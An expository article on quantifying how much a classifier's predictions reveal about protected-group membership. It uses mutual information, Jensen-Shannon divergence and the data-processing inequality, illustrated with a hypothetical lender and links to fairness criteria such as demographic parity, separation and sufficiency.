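# Measuring and Bounding How Much a Classifier's Predictions Reveal About Group Membership, with Mutual Information and Jensen-Shannon Divergence

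## What does it mean for a prediction to reveal a person's group?

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of several classes. Banks use classifiers to screen loan applications, insurers use related models to set prices, and some courts consult them about a defendant's likelihood of reoffending. The law, or a sense of fairness, often limits how far these outcomes may depend on a person's sex, ethnicity or age. Deleting the attribute from the inputs does not remove the dependence, because other inputs can stand in for it. Lee, Antonio and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes*, give the example of redlining, where a person's address serves as a proxy for ethnicity. Researchers therefore also measure how much the predictions differ across groups. They can do this with mutual information or the Jensen-Shannon divergence, two measures from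 information theory, the mathematics of communication and uncertainty, that are equal when the divergence is given the right weights.

A hypothetical lender has two equally large groups of applicants, A and B. Its classifier approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B. Out of 1,000 applicants, the lender approves 300 from A and 200 from B, and refuses 200 from A and 300 from B. An auditor (a person or model that tries to infer the group from the predictions) learns only whether an applicant got a loan. The auditor's best guess is group A after an approval and group B after a refusal, and either guess is right 60% of the time. Without the decision, any guess would be right 50% of the time.

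The input X is the loan application, and the true label Y is whether the applicant would repay. The model outputs a score S, which is a vector of class probabilities, such as 0.7 for repayment and 0.3 for default. The predicted label Ŷ is the class that the lender chooses, or samples at random, from that score. Here it amounts to approval or refusal. Z is the protected group, which predictions should not depend on. It can be a single attribute, such as sex, or a combination of several. In work on the robustness of image classifiers, it can be the background of a photograph.

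### Entropy, divergence and mutual information

Entropy measures how uncertain a variable is before anyone observes it:

H(Z) = −Σ_z P(z) ln P(z)

The entropy H(Z) is the average of −ln P(z), which is large for improbable values and small for probable ones. Natural logarithms give entropy in nats and base-2 logarithms give it in bits, with one nat equal to about 1.44 bits. For the lender's two equal groups, H(Z) is ln 2, which is about 0.693 nats or exactly one bit.

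The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution, P, is from another, Q:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ_x P(x) ln [P(x)/Q(x)]

This is the average, over outcomes drawn from P, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each outcome is under P than under Q. KL(P‖Q) is also the average number of extra nats per symbol needed to compress data from P with a code designed for Q instead of the best code for P. *Properties of Classical and Quantum Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (Briët and Harremoës, 2008) uses this fact to interpret the quantities below.

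Mutual information applies the KL divergence to a particular pair of distributions, the actual joint distribution of prediction and group, and the one that would hold if the two were independent:

I(Ŷ;Z) = Σ_{ŷ,z} P(ŷ,z) ln [P(ŷ,z) / (P(ŷ)P(z))]

The mutual information between the prediction Ŷ and the group Z is how much seeing the prediction reduces uncertainty about the group, on average. It equals H(Z) − H(Z|Ŷ), where H(Z|Ŷ) is the average entropy remaining after the prediction is seen. It also equals H(Ŷ) − H(Ŷ|Z), which is how much learning the group reduces uncertainty about the prediction, on average. *Fair Text Classification via Transferable Representations* (2025) uses the same definition for a classifier's output and a sensitive attribute, and traces the idea of reducing this quantity to research on fair classification from 2012 and 2013.

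For the lender, the four combinations of decision and group have probabilities 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3. Under independence each would have probability 0.25. The formula gives

I(Ŷ;Z) = 2 × 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.25) + 2 × 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.25) ≈ 0.109 − 0.089 = 0.020 nats,

or 0.029 bits. The auditor's side of the calculation gives the same answer. Before the decision the auditor's uncertainty about the group is 0.693 nats. After it, whichever way it went, the odds are 60 to 40, and the entropy of a 60–40 split is 0.673 nats.

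Sometimes the question is how much the prediction reveals beyond what another variable already explains. Conditional mutual information answers it:

I(Ŷ;Z|Y) = Σ_y P(y) Σ_{ŷ,z} P(ŷ,z|y) ln [P(ŷ,z|y) / (P(ŷ|y)P(z|y))]

We compute the mutual information between prediction and group separately for the applicants with each true label, then average the results over the labels.

Conditioning on the true outcome can lower or raise the mutual information between decision and group. Suppose that 60% of group A and 40% of group B would repay, and that the lender predicts repayment perfectly. The decisions carry 0.020 nats of information about the group, but I(Ŷ;Z|Y) is zero because every repayer gets a loan and no defaulter does. Now suppose that half of each group would repay, and that the lender approves the repayers in A and the defaulters in B. Both groups have a 50% approval rate, so the decision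 alone reveals nothing about the group. An auditor who also knows whether the applicant would repay can always identify the group, and I(Ŷ;Z|Y) is the full 0.693 nats. This is the "exclusive or" pattern, in which no variable predicts any other but any two determine the third. *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* (Gupta, Ferber and colleagues, 2021) discusses it as the classic case of synergistic information.

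### Why mutual information equals the Jensen-Shannon divergence

The auditor starts from a decision and tries to infer the person's group. An analyst inside the bank would more likely start from the groups and compare their approval rates. The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) formalises that comparison.

Write P_z for the distribution of predictions in group z, and π_z for the group's share of the population. Pooling everyone gives the mixture P̄ = Σ_z π_z P_z, which for the lender is an even split between approval and refusal. The JSD is the weighted average KL divergence from each group's distribution to the mixture:

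JSD_π = Σ_z π_z KL(P_z‖P̄) = H(P̄) − Σ_z π_z H(P_z)

The right-hand form expresses the same quantity in terms of entropy, as how much more varied the pooled predictions are than the predictions within a typical group. Jianhua Lin introduced the divergence under this name in 1991, in "Divergence Measures Based on the Shannon Entropy". Briët and Harremoës note that Robert Gallager had already studied the weighted expression in 1968 and proved that, for fixed weights, it is convex in the distributions.

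The identity with mutual information takes only a few lines. Gupta and colleagues write it out for a representation R, an intermediate encoding of the input from which a model makes later predictions, and the argument is the same with Ŷ in R's place. Start from the definition:

I(Ŷ;Z) = Σ_{ŷ,z} P(ŷ,z) ln [P(ŷ,z) / (P(ŷ)P(z))]

The joint probability P(ŷ,z) is P(z) times P(ŷ|z). Inside the logarithm, P(z) then appears above and below the line and cancels:

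I(Ŷ;Z) = Σ_{ŷ,z} P(ŷ,z) ln [P(ŷ|z) / P(ŷ)]

Next, split the sum by group. Each group contributes in proportion to its share, π_z = P(z):

I(Ŷ;Z) = Σ_z π_z Σ_ŷ P(ŷ|z) ln [P(ŷ|z) / P(ŷ)]

The inner sum is the KL divergence from group z's predictions to everyone's predictions. By the law of total probability, P(ŷ) = Σ_z π_z P(ŷ|z), so the distribution of everyone's predictions is exactly the mixture P̄. Hence

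I(Ŷ;Z) = Σ_z π_z KL(P_z‖P̄) = JSD_π

The argument uses no approximation and holds for any classifier. In the example, the KL divergence from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.5, 0.5) is 0.6 ln 1.2 + 0.4 ln 0.8, or about 0.020 nats. Group B's distribution is the mirror image and gives the same value, so the average is also 0.020 nats.

One might wonder why the comparison runs through the mixture, when the analyst could simply pick one group as the yardstick. Briët and Harremoës give the reason in an equation called the compensation identity. For any reference distribution Q,

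Σ_z π_z KL(P_z‖Q) = Σ_z π_z KL(P_z‖P̄) + KL(P̄‖Q)

The last term is never negative, and it is zero only when Q is the mixture. So the mixture is the single distribution closest on average to all the groups, and the JSD is the groups' average divergence from it. If the analyst measured both of the lender's groups against group B, the average divergence would be 0.041 nats. About half of that would come from using group B instead of the mixture as the reference.

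The same formulas apply to the score, with integrals replacing sums if the score is continuous, but the result can be quite different from the label's. Suppose a model gives every applicant in group A a repayment probability of 0.5, but gives half of group B 0.1 and the other half 0.9. If the lender samples its decisions from these scores, it approves half of each group and I(Ŷ;Z) is zero. Yet anyone who sees the score can identify the group with certainty, so I(S;Z) is 0.693 nats. Both groups have an average score of 0.5, so comparing averages would miss the difference. For this reason, Lee and colleagues prefer the JSD to a measure based on subgroup averages when they decide how heavily to penalise a model for unequal predictions.

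### The range of possible values

Mutual information is zero exactly when prediction and group are independent. *MIFair* (2026), a framework for measuring fairness across combinations of attributes, explains why independence gives every group the same distribution of predictions as the whole population. If the joint probability is the product P(ŷ)P(z), dividing by P(z) leaves P(ŷ|z) = P(ŷ). For a yes-or-no decision, this means all groups have the same approval rate.

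At the other extreme, the value is H(Z) and the prediction fully determines the group. A lender that approved everyone in group A and no one in group B would reach this maximum of 0.693 nats. The maximum follows from the JSD formula. Each group is part of the mixture, so P̄ assigns every outcome at least π_z times the probability that P_z assigns it. The ratio inside the logarithm is therefore at most 1/π_z, and the divergence for group z is at most ln(1/π_z). Averaging these limits over the groups gives Σ_z π_z ln(1/π_z), which is H(Z).

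Some classifiers cannot reach that ceiling, because mutual information also cannot exceed the entropy of the prediction, which is at most ln 2 nats for a yes-or-no decision. With three equally large groups, H(Z) is ln 3, or 1.099 nats, but a single approval or refusal can convey at most 0.693 nats. The example lender's approval rates differ by 20 percentage points, yet its 0.020 nats is only about 3% of its own ceiling. A figure in nats is easy to misread on its own because it can make such a gap look negligible.

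### Useful properties, and the choice of weights

The ceiling also keeps the JSD finite, whereas the KL divergence between two groups can be infinite. Suppose the lender approves 60% of group A and nobody in group B. KL(P_A‖P_B) is then infinite, because approval has probability zero in group B, while KL(P_B‖P_A) is 0.916 nats. The JSD with equal weights is 0.274 nats, whichever group comes first.

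That symmetry holds only for equal weights. The JSD is 0.183 nats if the group with the 60% approval rate makes up three quarters of the applicants, and 0.254 nats if it makes up one quarter.

The same definition works for any number of groups, which matters when protected attributes combine. For example, two sexes and two ethnic groups might form four equally large subgroups, with approval rates of 0.6 for women and 0.4 for men in one ethnic group, and the reverse in the other. Each sex and each ethnic group then has an average approval rate of 0.5, so predictions have zero mutual information with sex alone or ethnicity alone. Their mutual information with the combination is 0.020 nats, the same as in the lender example. Lee and colleagues follow earlier work in calling this problem fairness gerrymandering, and they detect it by computing the JSD over the combined subgroups. For a continuous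 attribute such as age, they first divide the range into bands. This can hide a dependence within a band, but it cannot create one, because predictions that are independent of exact age are also independent of age band.

For two equally weighted distributions, the square root of the JSD is a metric, meaning a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. The distance between two distributions is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third. *A new metric for probability distributions* (Endres and Schindelin, 2003) introduced this metric, and *Metrization of Powers of the Jensen–Shannon Divergence* (Okamura, 2025) gives a detailed proof of the inequality.

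The square root is necessary because the JSD itself violates the triangle inequality. For approval rates of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, the JSD between the outer two is 0.0201 nats, but the JSD between each of them and the middle one is only 0.0051, so going through the middle would be about half as long as going direct. With square roots, the direct distance is 0.1419 and the detour is slightly longer, at 0.1423. Okamura uses the same arrangement of three distributions to show that no power of the JSD above one half is a metric, as Osán, Bussandri and Lamberti had conjectured in *Monoparametric family of metrics derived from classical Jensen-Shannon divergence* (2017). As the outer rates approach the middle one, the JSD for each half of the detour approaches a quarter of the JSD between the outer two. When these are raised to the power α, the ratio of the detour to the direct distance approaches 2(1/4)^α,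 which is at least 1 only if α is at most one half.

The JSD depends on how the groups are weighted. Many textbook definitions give each of two groups a weight of one half, which is the same as weighting by group share when the groups are equally large, as in the lender example. When group sizes differ, weighting by share gives the mutual information for an applicant drawn at random from the people the lender serves. With equal weights, the JSD is instead the mutual information in an imagined population where all groups are the same size, or in a sample that an analyst has deliberately balanced. *DISCO* (2025), which concerns efficient model evaluation, proves the identity between JSD and mutual information for equal weights, with the index of a randomly chosen model in the role of the group. It also points out that copying entries in proportion to their probabilities turns unequal weights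 into equal ones. For example, three copies of group A's distribution and one of group B's, weighted equally, give the same JSD as single copies with weights of three quarters and one quarter.

Share weights are suited to measuring what an auditor learns from an ordinary decision, and with them the Jensen-Shannon divergence equals I(Ŷ;Z) in the real population. However, the result depends on who applies as well as on how the lender treats them, and a small group contributes little to it. Two banks with the same approval rate for each group can have different mutual information because they receive different proportions of applicants from each group. Equal weights are better for comparing how the banks treat the groups.

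## Which fairness requirement does each quantity measure?

With either choice of weights, I(Ŷ;Z) compares all of group A's applicants with all of group B's. Many people would accept a gap in approval rates if it disappeared among applicants who would repay, or among applicants with the same type of job. An analyst can check this by conditioning on the true label or the job type and measuring the information that remains, and each choice corresponds to a different fairness requirement.

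Demographic parity requires predictions to be independent of the group, and it holds exactly when I(Ŷ;Z) is zero. Separation, or equalized odds, requires predictions to be independent of the group among people with the same true label. Xu (2026) proves in *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* that separation holds exactly when I(Ŷ;Z|Y) is zero.

Sufficiency requires the true label to be independent of the group among people with the same prediction, which means I(Y;Z|Ŷ) is zero. If 80% of approved applicants from group A repay, 80% of those from group B must too. Benger and Ligett, in *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness*, equate sufficiency for a yes-or-no outcome with calibration within each group. Roughly, this means that applicants with a score of 0.8 have an 80% chance of repaying, whichever group they belong to.

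Conditional parity allows for a part of the input X, written X_c, that the analyst accepts as a legitimate reason for different treatment. Suppose the lender approves 70% of salaried applicants and 30% of self-employed ones, whatever their group, and that 75% of group A but only 25% of group B is salaried. The approval rates are then 60% and 40%, as in the running example, and I(Ŷ;Z) is 0.020 nats. But I(Ŷ;Z|X_c) is zero, because within each job type both groups have the same approval rate. This does not establish whether a lender ought to use job type. An analyst can also condition more finely, on matched sets of examples that are alike in everything relevant to the class.

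The table lists these requirements along with three narrower ones.

| Requirement | Quantity that must be zero | Meaning for the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | I(Ŷ;Z) | Both groups have the same approval rate |
| Separation (equalized odds) | I(Ŷ;Z\|Y) | Repayers have the same approval rate in both groups, and so do defaulters |
| Equal opportunity | I(Ŷ;Z\|Y=1) | Repayers have the same approval rate in both groups |
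| Predictive equality | I(Ŷ;Z\|Y=0) | Defaulters have the same approval rate in both groups |
| Sufficiency | I(Y;Z\|Ŷ) | Approved applicants are equally likely to repay in both groups, and so are refused ones |
| Conditional parity | I(Ŷ;Z\|X_c) | Within each job type, both groups have the same approval rate |
| Overall accuracy equality | I(1{Ŷ=Y};Z) | The lender is right equally often in both groups |

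The link with the Jensen-Shannon divergence also holds after conditioning on the label. For each true label, take the JSD between the groups' predictions among people with that label, weighting each group by its share of those people. I(Ŷ;Z|Y) is the average of these divergences over the labels. If groups A and B are the same size, and 60% of A and 40% of B would repay, A makes up 60% of the repayers but only 40% of the defaulters. A subgroup with few repayers contributes little to the average, and Benger and Ligett acknowledge that one could call this an unfair approach to fairness. Using the largest gap instead would avoid this problem, but they warn that overweighting rare examples can introduce statistical bias.

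### Three lenders with the same applicants

In the earlier example, 300 of the 500 applicants in group A and 200 of the 500 in group B would repay, and the lender predicts repayment perfectly. A second lender has the same error rates in both groups, approving 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters. A third can also identify repayers perfectly but must approve exactly half of each group, so it approves 250 of the 300 repayers in A, and all 200 repayers plus 50 defaulters in B. The values below are in nats.

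| Lender | Approval rates, A and B | I(Ŷ;Z) | I(Ŷ;Z\|Y) | I(Y;Z\|Ŷ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect predictions | 60%, 40% | 0.020 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal error rates | 56%, 44% | 0.007 | 0 | 0.013 |
| Equal approval rates | 50%, 50% | 0 | 0.055 | 0.075 |

The perfect predictor fails demographic parity only because the groups repay at different rates. *A Unified View of Group Fairness Tradeoffs Using Partial Information Decomposition* (Hamman and Dutta, 2024) mentions this case as a reason critics of parity prefer separation.

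The decisions of the lender with equal approval rates reveal nothing about the group by themselves. They become informative once the auditor knows the true label, because every repayer in B gets a loan but only five in six of those in A do. Among repayers, the overall approval rate is 90%, so the decisions have an entropy of 0.3251 nats. The entropy within group A, which makes up 60% of the repayers, is 0.4506 nats, and within group B it is zero. The decisions therefore reveal 0.3251 − 0.6 × 0.4506 ≈ 0.055 nats about the group among repayers, and the calculation for defaulters gives the same figure.

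The lender with equal error rates satisfies separation, but the people it approves repay at a higher rate in group A than in group B. It approves 280 people in A, of whom 240 (86%) repay, and 220 in B, of whom 160 (73%) repay.

The quantities in the table are not free to vary independently. *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts* (2021) relates them through the chain rule of mutual information:

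I(Ŷ;Z) + I(Y;Z|Ŷ) = I(Y;Z) + I(Ŷ;Z|Y)

Both sides equal the information that the prediction and the label together carry about the group. The auditor learns the prediction first on the left side and the label first on the right. Hertweck and Räz (2021), in *Gradual (In)Compatibility of Fairness Criteria*, call I(Y;Z) the legacy term because it depends on the world and not on the classifier. Here it is 0.020 nats. For the lender with equal approval rates, the equation is 0 + 0.075 = 0.020 + 0.055.

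Since I(Ŷ;Z|Y) is never negative, I(Ŷ;Z) and I(Y;Z|Ŷ) add up to at least 0.020 nats for these applicants. They can't both be zero, so no lender can satisfy both demographic parity and sufficiency. If the groups repaid at equal rates, the legacy term would be zero, and separation would hold exactly when parity and sufficiency both held.

Hamman and Dutta observed this constraint in Adult, a standard dataset for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Income there carries 0.037 bits (0.026 nats) of information about gender. They trained a neural network with penalties for violating parity, separation and sufficiency at once. I(Ŷ;Z) and I(Ŷ;Z|Y) fell to zero, to three decimal places, and I(Y;Z|Ŷ) was the full 0.037 bits. A model that gave everyone the same prediction would produce the same three values, so these results do not show that the network could still predict income.

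A public dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to assess a defendant's risk of rearrest, was about which of these requirements to apply. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared defendants with the same rearrest outcome and argued that the predictions were biased against Black defendants, which is a failure of separation. The developer replied that the scores were equally accurate for Black and white defendants, which is a version of sufficiency. According to Hertweck and Räz, both claims were correct. Researchers then proved that when groups have different rates of the outcome, an imperfect predictor cannot in general satisfy both requirements.

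### One formula for several requirements

*MIFair* expresses five of the requirements with a single template, I(B;Z), where B is a "benefit" variable that should not depend on the group. The analyst computes B from the predictions and, where necessary, the true labels. For demographic parity, B is the prediction Ŷ. For equal opportunity, it is the prediction among people with a positive true label, and for predictive equality, the prediction among people with a negative one. For equalized odds, the template becomes a sum of the mutual information for equal opportunity and for predictive equality, with positive weights that the analyst chooses. If the weights are the shares of repayers and defaulters, the sum is I(Ŷ;Z|Y). For overall accuracy equality, B records only whether the prediction was right.

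The choice of benefit can determine whether the value is zero. The lender with equal approval rates makes 50 mistakes in each group, so its value is zero for overall accuracy equality as well as for demographic parity. But its mistakes in A are all refusals of people who would repay, and its mistakes in B are all loans to people who default. The value is therefore 0.055 nats for both equal opportunity and predictive equality.

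*MIFair* notes in a footnote that raw values for different requirements are not generally directly comparable. One reason is that their upper limits differ. For these applicants, I(Ŷ;Z) cannot exceed 0.693 nats, and I(Ŷ;Z|Y) cannot exceed H(Z|Y), which is 0.673 nats. H(Z|Y) would be close to zero if the label almost determined the group.

For comparisons, *MIFair* suggests dividing by the entropy of the benefit. *Fairness Measures for Regression via Probabilistic Classification* (2020) divides by the entropy of the group instead, using H(Z) for parity, H(Z|Y) for separation and H(Z|Ŷ) for sufficiency. The two methods can rank classifiers differently. Suppose a very selective lender approves 2% of group A and nobody in group B, so that I(Ŷ;Z) is 0.007 nats. Dividing by the entropy of its decisions gives 12%, much worse than the 2.9% for the running example's lender. Dividing by the entropy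 of the group gives 1%, which is better than the running example's lender, still at 2.9%. Hertweck and Räz, who normalise by the group's entropy, say the philosophical meaning of a value between 0 and 1 is an open question.

### Is a value of zero enough?

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) argues that demographic parity does not ensure fairness, and credits the point to earlier work by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues. A lender can satisfy parity by approving the qualified applicants in one group and random applicants in the other, as long as the approval rates match. Hardt and colleagues add that this can happen naturally when the lender has little or no training data on one of the groups.

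Suppose a lender approves 250 applicants from group A who would all repay, and 250 applicants from group B chosen at random. I(Ŷ;Z) is zero. None of the borrowers from A default, but 150 of the 250 from B do. The lender also rejects half of the applicants from B who would repay, compared with a sixth of those from A. I(Ŷ;Z|Y) is 0.129 nats, more than twice the figure for the lender that chose carefully in both groups.

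Hardt and colleagues propose separation as a better requirement than parity. The random choices in group B violate separation, and separation always permits a perfect predictor, which parity rules out when groups repay at different rates.

However, separation does not test whether the recorded labels are themselves biased. *Fairness Under Feature Exemptions* (Dutta, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2020) describes an employer who scores candidates on a coding test and an aptitude test. The aptitude test gives one gender an extra point unrelated to knowledge, and the employer's past scores are the sum of the two tests. A model that reproduces those scores perfectly has I(Ŷ;Z|Y) = 0. Yet in the paper's example, where ability, knowledge and gender are independent coin flips, the scores carry 0.216 nats (0.311 bits) of information about gender, all of it from the biased test.

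The same could be true of the lender with perfect predictions. If half of each group would really repay, but faulty records show 60% and 40%, the values calculated from those records stay the same. The 0.020 nats would then come entirely from recording errors, which I(Ŷ;Z) would detect and I(Ŷ;Z|Y) would miss. This is the strongest case for parity, but it requires evidence from outside the data that the labels are wrong. In the COMPAS dispute, for instance, the label was rearrest, and Hertweck and Räz note that using arrests as a stand-in for crime may be problematic.

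Another defence of parity is that it would help to close the gap between groups over time. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) gives the example of 20 male applicants for a job, 16 of them qualified, and 20 female applicants, two of them qualified. An employer who makes nine offers and satisfies equalized odds hires eight men and one woman. Parity would require offers to four or five women when only two are qualified, and the example does not show that such hiring would increase the number of qualified applicants later.

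Parity is also easier to check in practice. *On Consequentialism and Fairness* (2020) points out that checking parity requires only the predictions, whereas equal opportunity and calibration require the true outcome for everyone, including people with a negative prediction. For example, a lender never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

These are good reasons to measure I(Ŷ;Z), but they do not resolve the objection about the lender who chooses at random from group B. Satisfying a different requirement would not settle whether decisions are fair either. Hertweck and Räz observe that a tool for bail decisions could satisfy demographic parity and still seem unjust to someone who opposes cash bail.

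### Legitimate and illegitimate influence

Apart from conditional parity, every requirement in the first table depends only on the joint distribution of label, group and prediction. Hardt and colleagues call such measures oblivious. They construct two scenarios in which label, group and score have the same joint distribution, so every oblivious measure, including I(S;Z), I(S;Z|Y) and I(Y;Z|S), has the same value in both. In the first scenario, the best score combines an applicant's financial activity with a stand-in for the group, such as a great-great-grandfather's profession. In the second, the best score is the applicant's wealth, which differs between groups and directly determines the chance of repayment. Using wealth is easier to defend than using ancestry, which looks like profiling. To satisfy separation, the lender has to drop ancestry in the first scenario and adjust wealth according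 to the person's group in the second.

Dutta and colleagues prove a similar result for measures that also use the model's features, including the accepted ones. For example, a coding test might be accurate for women but give men the opposite of the correct result. A model that knows each candidate's gender can undo the reversal and hire purely on ability. In a second case, the test is accurate for everyone, but the model reverses the result for men. If gender and ability are independent coin flips, then gender, test results and predictions have the same joint distribution in both cases, so I(Ŷ;Z) is zero and I(Ŷ;Z|X_c) is 0.693 nats in both. No measure computed from these data can be zero for the model that hires on ability and positive for the model that discriminates.

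Telling them apart requires a causal model, which describes how the group, Z, and other background factors, U, produce the features and the decision, Ŷ. A decision is counterfactually fair if changing the group while holding U fixed would not change the decision. Dutta and colleagues measure the total disparity as I(Z;(Ŷ,U)), which is zero exactly when the decision is counterfactually fair. It is zero for the model that hires on ability and 0.693 nats for the one that reverses the men's results.

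The next step is to separate the disparity that the accepted features explain from the rest. For this, they use partial information decomposition, which splits the information that two variables carry about a third. Unique information is present in only one of the two variables, redundant information is present in both, and synergistic information appears only when they are combined. For the prediction and the accepted features, this gives

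I(Ŷ;Z) = unique + redundant

I(Ŷ;Z|X_c) = unique + synergistic

Here the unique part is information about the group that is in the prediction but not in the accepted features. It is the smallest value of I(Ŷ;Z|X_c) over all joint distributions of the group Z, prediction Ŷ and accepted features X_c that preserve the distributions of (Z, Ŷ) and (Z, X_c). In the example where job type explains the lender's 60% and 40% approval rates, all 0.020 nats are redundant, and Dutta and colleagues would exempt them.

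Unique information avoids a false alarm that conditional parity can raise. Suppose a coding test gives one gender an extra point, but the employer studies candidates' code samples and hires on true ability alone. Gender has no influence on the decision, yet I(Ŷ;Z|X_c) is 0.347 nats, because the test score and true ability together can reveal a candidate's gender. The unique information is correctly zero. However, unique information can never exceed I(Ŷ;Z), so it misses disparity that other factors mask. If an employer shows a job advertisement only to skilled men and unskilled women, skilled women lose out, but both I(Ŷ;Z) and the unique information are zero.

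Dutta and colleagues therefore propose a measure that applies unique information to the background factors as well. It meets six conditions they consider desirable. For example, it is zero when the group has no causal influence, it equals the total disparity when there are no accepted features, and it never rises as the analyst accepts more features. Calculating it requires the true causal model, including background factors that analysts usually cannot observe, so they also propose simpler measures that meet only some of the conditions.

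Someone still has to decide which features to accept, and legislatures and courts sometimes do. The US Equal Pay Act allows gender differences in pay that merit or seniority can explain. In *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the US Supreme Court found that an employer's aptitude tests were not related to the job and ruled against the employer.

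## Why can later processing not reveal more about the group?

Each of these fairness requirements applies to one finished set of decisions. A bank that has turned its loan applications into a representation R may use R for many purposes, such as approving loans, setting interest rates and choosing who receives an advertisement. It would be easier to measure the dependence on the group once, in R, than in every set of decisions. This is possible because of the data-processing inequality, a theorem that processing a variable without new information about the group cannot increase what it reveals about the group.

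The theorem applies to the chain

Z → X → R → S → Ŷ

The arrows mean that each variable depends on the earlier ones only through the variable just before it. The model computes R from the application X and the score S from R, and the lender chooses or samples the predicted label Ŷ from S. Any of these steps can involve randomness, provided the randomness is unrelated to the group. Someone who knows R therefore learns nothing more about the group from Ŷ, so I(Ŷ;Z|R) is zero.

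The proof uses the chain rule. R and Ŷ together carry the same information about the group whichever of them the auditor sees first:

I(R;Z) + I(Ŷ;Z|R) = I(Ŷ;Z) + I(R;Z|Ŷ)

The second term on the left is zero, so

I(Ŷ;Z) = I(R;Z) − I(R;Z|Ŷ) ≤ I(R;Z)

The last step holds because conditional mutual information is never negative. I(R;Z|Ŷ) is the information lost in processing, or what the representation would still reveal to an auditor who had already seen the decision. The same argument works for every link in the chain:

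I(Ŷ;Z) ≤ I(S;Z) ≤ I(R;Z) ≤ I(X;Z) ≤ H(Z)

Suppose the example lender's model gives only three different scores, in these proportions:

| Score | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 40% | 60% |
| 0.6 | 20% | 30% |
| 0.9 | 40% | 10% |

The scores carry 0.063 nats (0.091 bits) of information about the group. If the lender approves everyone who scores above 0.5, the approval rates are again 60% and 40%, and the decisions carry 0.020 nats. The other 0.043 nats are lost because a score of 0.6, which is more common in group B, and a score of 0.9, which is much more common in group A, both lead to the same decision.

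With a threshold of 0.8, the lender approves 40% of group A and 10% of group B, and the decisions reveal all 0.063 nats of the scores' information about the group. This threshold loses no information because the two scores it rejects, 0.3 and 0.6, both give odds of two to three that the applicant belongs to A. No other decision rule based only on these scores could reveal more.

A step that the auditor can undo, such as converting probabilities to log-odds, leaves the information unchanged. Random noise reduces it. If the lender flipped a random 10% of its original decisions, the approval rates would be 58% and 42%, and the information would fall from 0.020 to 0.013 nats. Under a stronger form of the theorem, flipping each decision with probability δ multiplies the information by at most (1 − 2δ)², which is 0.64 when δ = 0.1.

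### The same rule for both groups

The theorem also applies to the distance between the groups. If two distributions pass through the same channel, meaning the same rule for turning inputs into outputs, they cannot move further apart. The channel turns the mixture of the inputs into the mixture of the outputs, so the KL divergence from each group's distribution to the mixture cannot rise. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the average of these KL divergences, so it cannot rise either. In the example, the threshold of 0.5 lowers the KL divergence to the mixture from 0.054 to 0.020 nats for group A and from 0.072 to 0.020 nats for group B.

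Later processing also cannot increase total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For the scores in the table, this distance is 0.3, because 40% of group A and 10% of group B score 0.9. If applicants are approved from these scores alone, the two groups' approval rates can therefore differ by at most 30 percentage points.

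All of this assumes that the lender treats the same score the same way for both groups. Suppose half of each group scores 0.6 and the other half 0.9, so the scores reveal nothing about group membership. If the lender sets a threshold of 0.5 for group A and 0.8 for group B, it approves everyone in A and half of B. Its decisions then carry 0.216 nats of information about group membership, because the lender used the group to set the threshold.

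Using the group can also reduce the dependence. *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Debiasing Trained Machine Learning Models* (Alabdulmohsin and Lucic, 2021) adjusts a trained model's decisions by setting a separate threshold for each group and randomizing some decisions near it. On the Adult income dataset, this cut the gap between the sexes in a random forest's rate of positive predictions from 38 percentage points to 1. The inequality allows either outcome because it sets no limit on a rule that takes the group as an input.

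### One bound for every later classifier

If I(R;Z) is small, the predictions of any classifier later built on R alone can reveal little about the group, whatever the classifier predicts and however complex it is. *Generating Fair Universal Representations using Adversarial Models* (Kairouz, Liao and colleagues, 2019) applies this argument to an organisation that publishes data without knowing how others will use it. The paper proves that if the representation is independent of the group, every algorithm that uses only the representation satisfies demographic parity. Independence makes I(R;Z) zero, and I(Ŷ;Z) can be neither negative nor larger than I(R;Z), so it is zero too.

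Their experiments tested how well this works when the independence is only approximate. They trained an encoder to alter face photographs so that an adversary could not identify the person's gender, while limiting how much each image could change. The encoder was not trained for any particular later task. The adversary's accuracy fell from about 94% to 62%, compared with 54.6% for always guessing "male". Other models then used the altered images to predict ethnicity and age. The largest gender gap in predictions of any ethnicity fell from 0.14 to 0.03, and the largest gap for any year of age fell from 0.046 to 0.015.

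The adversary's guess is computed from R, so its information about the group is at most I(R;Z). The adversary's 62% therefore does not provide the upper limit that the theorem requires. A poor guess may mean that the representation contains little information about the group, or that the adversary failed to find it. Gupta and colleagues warn that a more powerful adversary than the one used in training may uncover hidden bias. They also point out that the inequality alone is not enough to determine how large a gap in approval rates a given amount of information allows.

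A bound on group information covers only the step where it is applied and the steps after it. If a classifier ignores an applicant's address, I(Ŷ;Z) could be zero even though the representation contains the address, and another classifier built on the same representation could use it to separate the groups. *Model Patching* (Goel, Gu et al., 2020) bounds the information in the prediction, on the grounds that a model's features matter only insofar as they affect its output. This is enough for a single classifier, but not for a representation that other people will reuse.

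### What happens after conditioning on the true label

The inequality also holds among people with the same true label:

I(Ŷ;Z|Y) ≤ I(R;Z|Y)

The same proof applies separately to repayers and defaulters, and the two resulting bounds are then averaged. The result holds even if the classifier also receives the true label, because everyone being compared has the same label. If the representation is independent of the group among repayers and among defaulters, every decision based on the representation alone satisfies separation.

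This guarantee applies to only one label. A representation that satisfies it for loan repayment may fail it for insurance claims, because the people who repay loans are not the same people who make claims. Kairouz and colleagues therefore note that a representation designed for equalized odds must account for the later task, whereas one designed for demographic parity need not.

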